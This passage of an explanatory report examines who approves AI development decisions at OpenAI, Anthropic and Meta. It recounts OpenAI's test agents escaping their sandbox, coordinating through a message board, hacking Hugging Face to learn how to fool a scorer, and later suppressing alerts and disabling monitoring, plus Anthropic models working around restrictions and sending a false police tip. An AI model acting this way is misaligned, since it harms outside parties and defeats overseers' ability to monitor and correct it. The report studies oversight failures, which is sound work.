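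These steps would have been sensible against an outside intruder, who might give up or go elsewhere, but OpenAI itself was about to launch thousands of these agents again with the same tasks. Agents were back on the internet within minutes of midnight GMT on July 8.

OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Yet a team had seen the board in May, and on-call responders had identified it eight days earlier.

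OpenAI hasn't said who approved the restart, or whether that person needed anyone's permission. Its list of reforms includes clarifying who has the right to pause an activity and who approves restarting it, which suggests that this was unclear in July.

### July 8 to 21: Hugging Face finds out first

OpenAI already had monitors that read the reasoning its models write out as they work, but it didn't run them on these hacking tests. It says it had concentrated its monitoring on employees' use of coding agents. Nobody outside the company knows who left the tests unmonitored, or whether they did so deliberately.

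The best account of the following days is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't contain.

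Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. On July 17 OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On July 19 an alert about the package server led OpenAI's responders back to ExploitGym, and they began shutting the tests down. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public the next day.

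The investigators from METR and Redwood can't settle who was at fault inside OpenAI, because the company's response and planned remedies were outside their scope. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. They took no payment, spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had about 1,300 transcripts. They admit that worries about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings. The public therefore has decent independent evidence about what the agents did, but has to rely mostly on OpenAI for what its employees knew and decided.

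METR has since urged companies to log such incidents and have the causes of the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Why the power to stop a release didn't help

OpenAI's release procedure starts with tests, and reviewers then read the results. But the tests can be the most dangerous part of the procedure. To find out what a model can do, OpenAI switches off the protections that customers get and gives the model hard hacking tasks and a lot of computing time, all before the Safety Advisory Group has a report to read. Whoever approves a test can't see its results first, so they have to go by what earlier models did or assume the worst.

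A running test also differs from a release in that it continues unless someone stops it, whereas a release waits for someone to approve it. On June 27, any doubt therefore favoured letting the test continue. The responders had the practical means to intervene, since they took the server down on July 5 and blocked the test altogether on July 20. But OpenAI seems to have had no rule requiring someone to justify continuing.

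The SSC's power over releases can't fill that gap unless someone is required to bring tests and internal use to the SSC, or to a reviewer who reports to it. On paper, the *Preparedness Framework* covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. But the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which California can enforce, mostly covers models released outside the company, as Not For Private Gain notes. OpenAI's account of the break-in doesn't mention anyone needing permission to start or restart ExploitGym.

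A board committee can't approve every test, but it could require someone outside the research team to approve any hacking test with the protections off, and any restart after agents have escaped. The July 7 restart would have been an easy case to refer upwards, because the tests had already stopped and waiting another few days would have done little harm.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the workloads using the prototype's family of models by July 23, except for one version it found later, and stopped all training and use of the prototype on July 25. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the tighter safeguards to both the break-in and the early evidence that Astra might be Critical,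 so it's hard to know how long OpenAI would have paused for the break-in alone.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that slowing down should mean taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not waiting for a fixed period. By that measure, the hold on the large run is a better sign than the two-week pause, because OpenAI tied the hold's end to new security requirements. However, OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met them, as it did with Astra's release.

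The permanent changes matter more for sign-off:

- OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning in all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For models of Astra's class, the rule covers every use with tools.
- When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, the responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm.
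- Before employees can use models like Astra internally, the models must go through an alignment evaluation, a check on whether they stay within the limits people set. OpenAI describes this evaluation as "blocking", so a bad result can keep a model out of internal use.

The 30-minute rule is the most important of these because it changes the default from continuing a test to pausing it. Better monitoring alone might not have been enough, since on June 27 a tool raised an alert and people understood what was happening, but the test continued. If OpenAI had treated that alert as severe, the new rule would have required a pause, because the responders already knew it was not a false alarm.

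The evaluation before internal use comes closest to a real sign-off, but OpenAI hasn't said who judges the result or whether the chief executive can clear a model over their objections. It may also come too late in a case like this, because the agents escaped during training and testing. According to the lawsuit California later filed, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents in internal use could also suppress alerts and disable the monitoring, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) recounts.

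### Whether OpenAI should have seen it coming

OpenAI says in its defence that it had tested the isolated computers, that the agents combined flaws nobody had known about, and that its customers were never exposed to models running this way. It has some evidence for the last point. After the break-in, it built a test to measure how readily a model attacks the systems around it during ExploitGym. That tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses in production. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, on records of the incident. It found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI concludes from this retrospective testing that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the break-in.

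That is reassuring for customers, but it's a weak excuse for the tests. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters that block hacking, because they would have spoiled the measurement. A monitor that only watches and alerts a human would not have. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim is somewhat generous, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the event and used hindsight to make it better at catching this kind of behaviour, but it supports the critics' point that closer supervision was possible.

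Not For Private Gain argues that the break-in was foreseeable and avoidable, citing the June 27 advice, the July 7 restart and an OpenAI employee's remark that "related incidents have been happening for a while". An earlier incident had also affected Hugging Face. On May 26, agents in an unrelated research workload used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository there, though OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone noticed at the time. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, said in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that one focus of the job had been what happens when models can cheat their way through the infrastructure they run on.

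The people deciding on June 27 and July 7 needed to know that agents were already escaping their limits, and some employees did know. Critics have the benefit of hindsight, and nobody could reasonably have predicted the exact flaws or the scale of the attack, but those decisions didn't require predicting either. OpenAI partly concedes this. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post the same day that they "should have".

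### California's lawsuit

California's AI safety law didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in. According to KQED, the law excludes this kind of safety evaluation and covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, opened an investigation in September and sued on November 16, 2026, under broader laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. He sued both OpenAI's business and the OpenAI Foundation, whose board includes the SSC.

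In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed his investigation. He writes that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If true, this allegation would help explain how a warning could stay with one team from May to July.

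IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that Bonta wants a court order changing how OpenAI develops and tests models, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Counting every misleading statement to a user could make the total far larger. The court order matters more than the penalties because it could give a judge a say over internal tests that no outsider now has to approve.

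OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI has investigated the incident openly and will keep working with Bonta's office. The case could force OpenAI to reveal who received the June 27 advice, who approved the restart and what the SSC knew, much as Musk's lawsuit revealed the committee's two formal delays. As of late November, no ruling on any of the state's claims had been reported.

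## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

OpenAI hasn't said who approved the July 7 restart of its hacking tests. Anthropic's rules at least make two people responsible for going ahead with a model. They are the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee who runs the company's policy on catastrophic risk. No outsider can veto their decisions, and the board has to agree in only one kind of case. To compensate, Anthropic lets other people see and criticise what the two have approved. How much that helps depends on when those people see it and what they can do about it.

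### Two signatures and no tiebreak

Most of the process centres on a Risk Report, a long document in which Anthropic explains what its models can do, how they might contribute to a catastrophe and what the company does to prevent it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the RSO together make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. They can reject a favourable report or approve one that colleagues have criticised.

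Anthropic hasn't written down what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. The natural reading is that both must approve, because the policy separately lists approving development and deployment decisions among the RSO's duties. That would give each a veto over the other. But the RSO is an employee, and the policy has no rule about who appoints or can dismiss them. If the chief executive can replace an RSO who says no, the RSO's veto is much weaker.

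In the earlier invented example, the senior reviewer missed 30% of dangerous models. If two such people each had a veto and made mistakes independently, 9% (0.30 × 0.30) would get through. If the chief executive settled every disagreement, 30% would get through. If half of each person's misses came from a shared cause, such as a financial stake in the same company, about 18% would get through even with two vetoes.

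The RSO and Amodei very likely share a stake in Anthropic's success. In October 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, would become RSO, succeeding Sam McCandlish, then its chief technology officer. Both are co-founders, as is Amodei. Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced a successor, so Kaplan is probably still in the post. In its account of the company's October 2026 filing to go public, Fortune reports that the seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which implies that Kaplan holds some. The pledge weakens the financial incentive to approve a release, though a founder may want the company to win for other reasons.

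Having a founder in this job has advantages. An ordinary compliance officer who blocked a flagship model might not keep the job for long, but a chief executive would find it hard to push aside a co-founder who knows the science and has the staff's respect. At OpenAI, Murati could check the story about the lawyers because of her seniority. However, a founder can't easily offer a different point of view.

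The RSO also reviews major contracts, checks whether the policy gets enough resources and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". That last duty could matter more than the signature, because whoever interprets a rule can decide that it doesn't apply in a particular case.

### Reports that don't wait for the model

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each release. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. For a model that only employees use, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks. In the next Risk Report, the company must review how it made any such decision and whether the decision still seems reasonable.

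So employees may be using a model well before any outsider can read about its dangers. For example, the August 2026 Risk Report described Model 2, a system somewhat more capable than Anthropic's public models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it has no current plans to release it. Anthropic was less confident in this report's assessment than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models.

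Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before giving employees access. According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, this review was much shorter than the full process, consisted mostly of discussions among key people and relied largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic first tried the model in a few places with better controls, which is more than OpenAI is known to have done before its July tests. But if the most capable model is never released, the shorter review before internal use is the one that matters.

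### When the board has to agree

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of a decision after it is made. However, both must approve the Risk Report if a major role in the decision to go ahead is played by what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own models make little difference because other companies' models pose the danger anyway.

An extra check is sensible here because every developer can make the same argument about every other developer, and if they all accept it, they all go ahead. If Anthropic relies on this argument while believing that AI risk across the industry is high, it must also compare its safeguards with competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

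The RSO decides whether the argument played a major role. That question doesn't arise if the two signatories rate the risk from Anthropic's own models as low, because they then don't need to refer to other developers. In August, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their makers would reject, as "low". The board's right to approve therefore depends on a risk rating that the board doesn't approve. There is no public sign that the exception has ever applied.

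In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund suggest a simpler rule requiring the board to sign off on any model above a certain level of capability. They think this would impose fairly little burden. It would also leave less room for interpretation, though someone would still have to measure the capability, and the board would still be reading a report by the company's own staff.

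### What employees can do

Anthropic shares the final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, it promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made the change because the company has grown and some of the information is sensitive. This is plausible, since information is harder to keep secret when thousands of people have it. Anthropic hasn't said who chooses the employees who receive the unredacted report.

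These readers can notice a false statement, or a public version that leaves out something important. OpenAI's staff can only ask for a summary of the results and the recommendation, so Anthropic's rule is clearly stronger. A chief executive who knows that 200 colleagues will read the evidence has a reason not to sign a bad report. But those colleagues get the final text after the decision and can't block anything. Their influence comes from arguing, resigning or going public. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. Without that promise, resigning or going public would be much riskier.

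Employees can also report breaches of the policy, anonymously if they like. Under the 2025 version, they notified the RSO. Now they can choose another executive who doesn't report to the RSO, and if the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those Anthropic couldn't substantiate, so an executive can't keep a complaint from the board by finding it groundless.

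The policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, to whom the other executive presumably reports. A bigger limitation is that this channel covers only breaches of the policy. If the two signatories read the evidence, ignore a well-founded objection and approve a dangerous model, they have probably followed the policy, because it leaves the decision to them. An engineer who disagrees with their decision would then have no violation to report.

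### What the Trust can do

Since version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy. The company must also brief the trustees regularly. If the trustees worry that the staff have all missed the same thing, they can bring in someone with different expertise. As of the August report, thezvi notes, they had not requested a review, and he thinks they should request one for the next report.

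The Trust's trustees can't halt a release. According to Fortune's account of the share filing, the Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The seven co-founders, through their own company, hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The Trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

This gives the trustees real leverage, because a board that they chose could dismiss a chief executive who had lost their confidence. But firing the chief executive would be a clumsy way to stop one model. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, and he returned within days. OpenAI's SSC can now delay a release without firing anyone. Anthropic's trustees have less to lose financially by rejecting a release than OpenAI's overlapping boards do, but they have occasion to reject one only under the marginal-risk exception.

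### Outside reviewers

About once a year, Anthropic must commission a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The check explicitly excludes the substance of Anthropic's decisions. An auditor could find that staff ran a test late or that nobody sent the report to the Trust, but would pass a badly mistaken decision that was on time and well documented.

Reviewers of the Risk Reports themselves see nearly everything, can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and are free to publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information. But a review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so heavy that an outside reader couldn't judge the conclusion. Even then, Anthropic sends the report out within a week of giving it to the board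 and the Trust, and the reviewers have 30 days to comment, so the chief executive and the RSO will normally have signed before the comments arrive. The company says it will try to get reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report.

Anthropic also decides when a model has crossed the threshold, and it rewrote the definition in February, April and July 2026. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automating research plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. The August report gives some idea of how far models are from the threshold. On a test of diagnosing problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8%, according to thezvi, below the 85% that the company associates with being able to replace its research staff. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, scored 54.8%.

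Without being obliged to, Anthropic has invited several reviews from METR, the nonprofit that also investigated the Hugging Face break-in:

- In October 2025 METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the company's work or its safety research. Anthropic (2025) gave METR and an internal stress-testing team all the redacted text and edited the report in response to their comments.
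- In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It assessed both the original and a revised draft, and found the evidence in the revised one generally clear, with room for more analysis.
- In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's first full Risk Report, from February, that dealt with automated research. This was the most critical of the three.

Anthropic had concluded in February that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about what the model could do. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, that the questions were too coarse and that people are bad at answering such surveys accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no and overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research dangerously before automating it completely.

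METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate and wrote that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a key field. That is a fair way to judge the model in May, but it can't justify the decision to release it in February, when that evidence didn't exist.

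There is no public evidence that any of these reviews changed a decision about a model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text after both of the 2026 reviews, and the reviews may also make the next report more careful. But all three concerned models that were already in use, so the reviewers could not have prevented their deployment.

### From a rule to a judgement

In October 2024, after the first year of its policy, Anthropic disclosed some small failures to follow it. The company had finished one round of tests three days late and had changed some test tasks without updating the policy. Some tests left out standard ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. In one domain, the tests weren't designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for.

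Anthropic judged that all of this posed minimal risk. The delay was trivial, and few companies would have mentioned it. The weak tests matter more because they can make a model look less capable than it is, and the staff, the RSO and the board would all have read the same results. Anthropic responded in part by relaxing the rules, for example by extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

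Anthropic did better in May 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the people who wanted to go ahead to show that a model was well short of a danger threshold. If they couldn't, the company would act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological or chemical weapon, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft, without having established that they were necessary.

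The company spent money and effort on this because doubt counted against the model. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts works the same way. But in the same month, Anthropic narrowed the security half of the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users and hardly at all from the few employees who could steal a model. That may well be right, but Anthropic should have settled the question before the standard was about to apply.

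The chief executive may have had less power to clear a model under those rules than he has now. In an online discussion of Anthropic's 2024 announcement, one reader complained that everything depended on the personal judgement of Amodei and Kaplan, and that a chief executive has a huge incentive to release. Another replied that the two could only approve or reject a report in which staff had already argued that the model was below the threshold. On that reading, they could overrule staff who wanted to clear a model, but they couldn't clear one without such a report, because the stricter safeguards then applied automatically. The first reader accepted the point. The text supports this reading, though it is a generous one because the staff who wrote the report worked for Amodei.

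In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like. It decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a much higher one and dropped the old policy's central promise not to train or deploy a potentially catastrophic model without adequate safeguards.

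Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and to work for the public benefit. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a very expensive upgrade or a pause.

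Williams and Freund accept much of this. They point out that the promise was never as firm as it sounded, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They prefer an honest policy to one that the company wouldn't follow. But they think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse. They add that a pause would alarm the public and governments in a way that a paragraph in a Risk Report won't, and that the new reports still leave Anthropic largely assessing its own work.

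Part of the promise remains. Anthropic says it will delay if it has a clear lead with a model above the research threshold and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained, or if every competitor with such a model has stronger safeguards. It can also pause at any other time.

The change weakened a promise and also altered sign-off. Under the old policy, a chief executive who wanted to release a model without the required safeguards had to break a published rule, invoke the footnote or get the board to change the rule. He and the RSO also had to tell the board and the Trust before going ahead. Now he needs the RSO to agree that the benefits justify the risks, and they report to the board after they have approved the assessment. Anthropic's argument about incentives is good, because people do avoid findings that would cost them a fortune. But the new policy also gives people a reason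 to avoid certain findings, since a finding of high risk can bring in the board and a finding that research is automated can bring in outside reviewers.

### What the reports missed

In a correction in the August 2026 report, Anthropic acknowledged that for eleven months it had not applied the filters that block help with biological weapons to its chats with the contractors who rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap was still open when the company published its February Risk Report, which hadn't considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". It thinks the gap very probably did no harm, but now considers it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

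The experts who wrote the February report, the colleagues who criticised it and the two people who approved it shared a blind spot, because they all worked from an account of the company's systems that omitted one. METR missed the omission too, though its review dealt with automated research. Giving any of these people a veto would have made no difference. An outsider with the right to inspect the systems, and not just the report, might have had a better chance of noticing the omission.

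After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which models had got into real websites. It had noticed none of them at the time, so thezvi finds it hard to trust the company's claim that it would notice a misbehaving model. In a follow-up letter in September, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, complained that Anthropic hadn't fully answered whether it could affirm that there were no other incidents.

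In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on other people's websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and that in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. The site marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic took two months to find and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

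Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It deserves some credit for investigating and for publishing what it found, and the suspension is stricter than OpenAI's response on July 7, which was to fix the known faults and carry on. But the Responsible Scaling Policy, like OpenAI's framework, mainly covers models that are in use or about to be. It doesn't require the RSO to approve an evaluation before it starts, even when the model being tested can reach the internet.

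## Meta's approval of chatbot rules for minors

The people who approved Anthropic's February report could not have seen the missing filters, because the report left them out. At Meta, by contrast, several departments approved a bad rule that was set out in writing. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages. It set out what behaviour staff and contractors should accept from Meta's chatbots when building and training them. The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". In one example of acceptable behaviour, a chatbot admired the body of a shirtless eight-year-old.

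According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Anyone who read the relevant page of Meta's standards could have objected to what it said, whereas the testers who doubted OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update when it launched could base their objections only on an impression.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Horwitz that the passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them. He said Meta should never have allowed such conversations. Meta already prohibited sexualized role play between adults and minors, he said, but he admitted that it had enforced its rules inconsistently. Meta declined to share the revised document, so outsiders couldn't check what had replaced the passages.

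### How a rule can collect approvals and no reader

If the passages contradicted Meta's policies, as Stone said, then the people whose job was to know those policies approved them anyway. They may not have read that page, or they may have read it and thought it acceptable. The second explanation has some support. The drafters specifically forbade chatbots to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable, and people don't usually write such a fairly exact rule by accident. They also wrote that the standards didn't necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" behaviour. A reviewer who understands a document as the limit of what the company will tolerate may approve things that they would never recommend.

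Horwitz doesn't report what each department had to check. A lawyer may sign to confirm that a rule is legal, a policy specialist to confirm that the company can defend it, and an engineer to confirm that staff can train a model on it. They can all sign honestly without anyone having asked whether a chatbot should flirt with a child. That question seems closest to the chief ethicist's job. Horwitz's summary doesn't mention the child safety team, though Meta may have counted it as part of public policy.

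Requiring more signatures can also make each reviewer less careful. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that four people must approve every rule. Each misses 30% of the bad rules they study and approves whatever they don't study, and their choices and mistakes are independent. If all four study every rule, fewer than 1% of bad rules get through. If each studies only one rule in ten and trusts the others with the rest, each lets through 93% of bad rules, and together they let through 0.93⁴, or about 75%. A single reviewer who studied nine rules in ten would let through 37%.

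A company can do better with one reviewer who knows that refusing is their job than with four who each assume it is someone else's. Reviewers also have an incentive to sign, because anyone who refuses has to explain the delay to three other departments, which would share any later blame for an approval. In the replies that Horwitz printed, Stone called the passages an error but did not say who had made it.

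### What the New Mexico documents record

Another possible reason for the approvals is that the departments thought the chief executive wanted permissive rules. The evidence on his views comes from a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed against Meta in December 2023 for failing to protect children on its platforms. Shortly afterwards, Meta released its AI companions, chatbots that play a character and can act as a friend or a romantic partner.

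The chatbots therefore became part of the case late. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that Torrez won a November 7, 2025 hearing over whether to include Meta's chatbot records. Meta had objected that producing them so close to the deadline for evidence was "entirely infeasible."

Some of the records became public on January 26, 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes emails and messages from early 2024, when Meta was preparing and releasing the companions. The documents cited in the filing contain other people's accounts of what Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, thought, but nothing he wrote himself. Those accounts differ from one question to the next.

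| Question | What staff wanted | What colleagues wrote about Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| May adults create romantic companions who are under 18? | No | He also said no (message, February 2024) |
| May companions have sexually explicit conversations with minors? | Some objected to sexual and romantic companions altogether | Not with younger teens, at least (same message) |
| How strict should the rules be overall? | Unclear, but somebody had proposed stricter ones | "Less restrictive than proposed", with racier talk for adults (meeting summary, February 20, 2024) |
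| Should parents be able to switch the chatbots off? | Yes | He rejected parental controls (messages, March 2024) |

In its filing, the state alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations and declined to impose reasonable limits that would have protected children from sexually exploitative conversations. Stone replied that the state was "cherry-picking" documents. He said that even those documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit companions shouldn't be available to younger users and that adults shouldn't be able to create underage romantic companions.

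Stone is right about the underage companions. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, had written that such a product wasn't "advisable or defensible", and Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block it. According to the only available account, Zuckerberg sided with them.

On parental controls, the documents support the state's case. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way to turn the chatbots off, but the leaders of the generative AI group had pushed back, "stating Mark decision". The same exchange mentions work on romantic chatbots that Meta would allow under-18s to use. If the account is accurate, the chief executive overruled staff to clear the product without a protection they wanted in place before minors used it.

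But that account is second-hand at best. The leaders of the AI group wanted the product, and citing the boss's decision is a convenient way to end an argument. Murati testified that she checked a similar claim at OpenAI, but Reuters doesn't report anyone at Meta checking with Zuckerberg. Whether or not the claim was true, the safety staff stopped getting a hearing once somebody had used his name.

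According to the summary of the February meeting, Zuckerberg wanted to frame the matter around "general principles of choice and non-censorship". This is a weak argument against parental controls, which would have given parents a choice, though it is a respectable one about adults. The messages Reuters quotes don't include his reasons for rejecting the controls.

His reported position also distinguished explicit talk, which he wanted to block for younger teens at least, from romantic talk. The content standards quoted in *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* later allowed romantic talk with children but forbade chatbots to describe sexual actions to a child in role play. The drafters may have been working out the details of a direction set by Meta's leadership, but no public evidence confirms this, and it wouldn't explain an example about an eight-year-old.

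Opposition extended beyond specialists. Nick Clegg, who ran global policy until early 2025, wrote that Meta's approach was unwise and worried that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions. None of these people seems to have had a veto. Zuckerberg also chairs Meta's board, so an employee who appealed to the directors would still have been appealing partly to him.

### What changed, and who caused it

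Meta removed the passages on romantic talk with children in August 2025, after Horwitz asked about them and before he published. The company confirmed this sequence, so outside exposure very likely prompted the removal. Markey's letter slightly overstates the case in saying that Meta didn't revise the rules until Reuters had made them public, though the questions did come from Reuters.

In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found Meta's chatbots engaging in sexual role play on accounts of all ages, and EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, notes that Meta changed some limits for minors only after press reports. Yet the written permission stayed in the standards for roughly four more months. A company can treat a chatbot's harmful output as a technical fault, but that is much harder to do with a rule that its own lawyers and ethicist have approved.

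In October 2025, Meta announced parental controls, including a way to turn off teenagers' one-on-one chats with AI characters starting in early 2026. Mosseri and Wang (2025) presented the controls in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* as part of Meta's commitment to teenagers' safety. Associated Press (2025) reported that parents would not be able to turn off Meta AI, the general assistant. According to the employees, staff had asked for an off switch about nineteen months earlier.

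Meta hadn't launched those controls when it said on January 23, 2026, that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide until a new version was ready (Reuters, 2026). A spokesperson told The Verge that the company didn't want to build the controls twice, once for the old characters and once for the new (reprinted in Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters*). That is a sensible engineering reason, but it doesn't explain why teenagers could use the old characters without the controls for the three months before.

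Fortune (2026) noted that the suspension came days before the New Mexico trial. It also came three days before the internal messages became public, and Meta knew what they contained because it had handed them over. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the lawsuit played a part. In response to the claim that it had neglected parents, Meta also said that parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram, as quoted in Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. Being able to see this gives parents some help, but less than being able to turn the chatbots off.

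The insiders' objections eventually mattered as evidence. Sinha, Davis and Clegg had put their views in writing, and a court case made them public two years later. An insider may also have given Reuters the content standards, though Horwitz doesn't say how he got them. Unfortunately, executives elsewhere may conclude from this that staff should put fewer objections in writing.

### What the court decided

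In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had made misleading statements and taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience, as Associated Press' *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026) reports. The jury counted 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million. The trial was mainly about social media, so the verdict is weaker evidence about the chatbot decisions than the size of the penalties suggests.

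After a second trial phase, held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on August 6 that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. His *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026) ordered the company to pay another $567 million, mostly for treating young people. He attributed the harm mainly to features that keep teenagers scrolling and to algorithms that recommend children's accounts to predatory adults.

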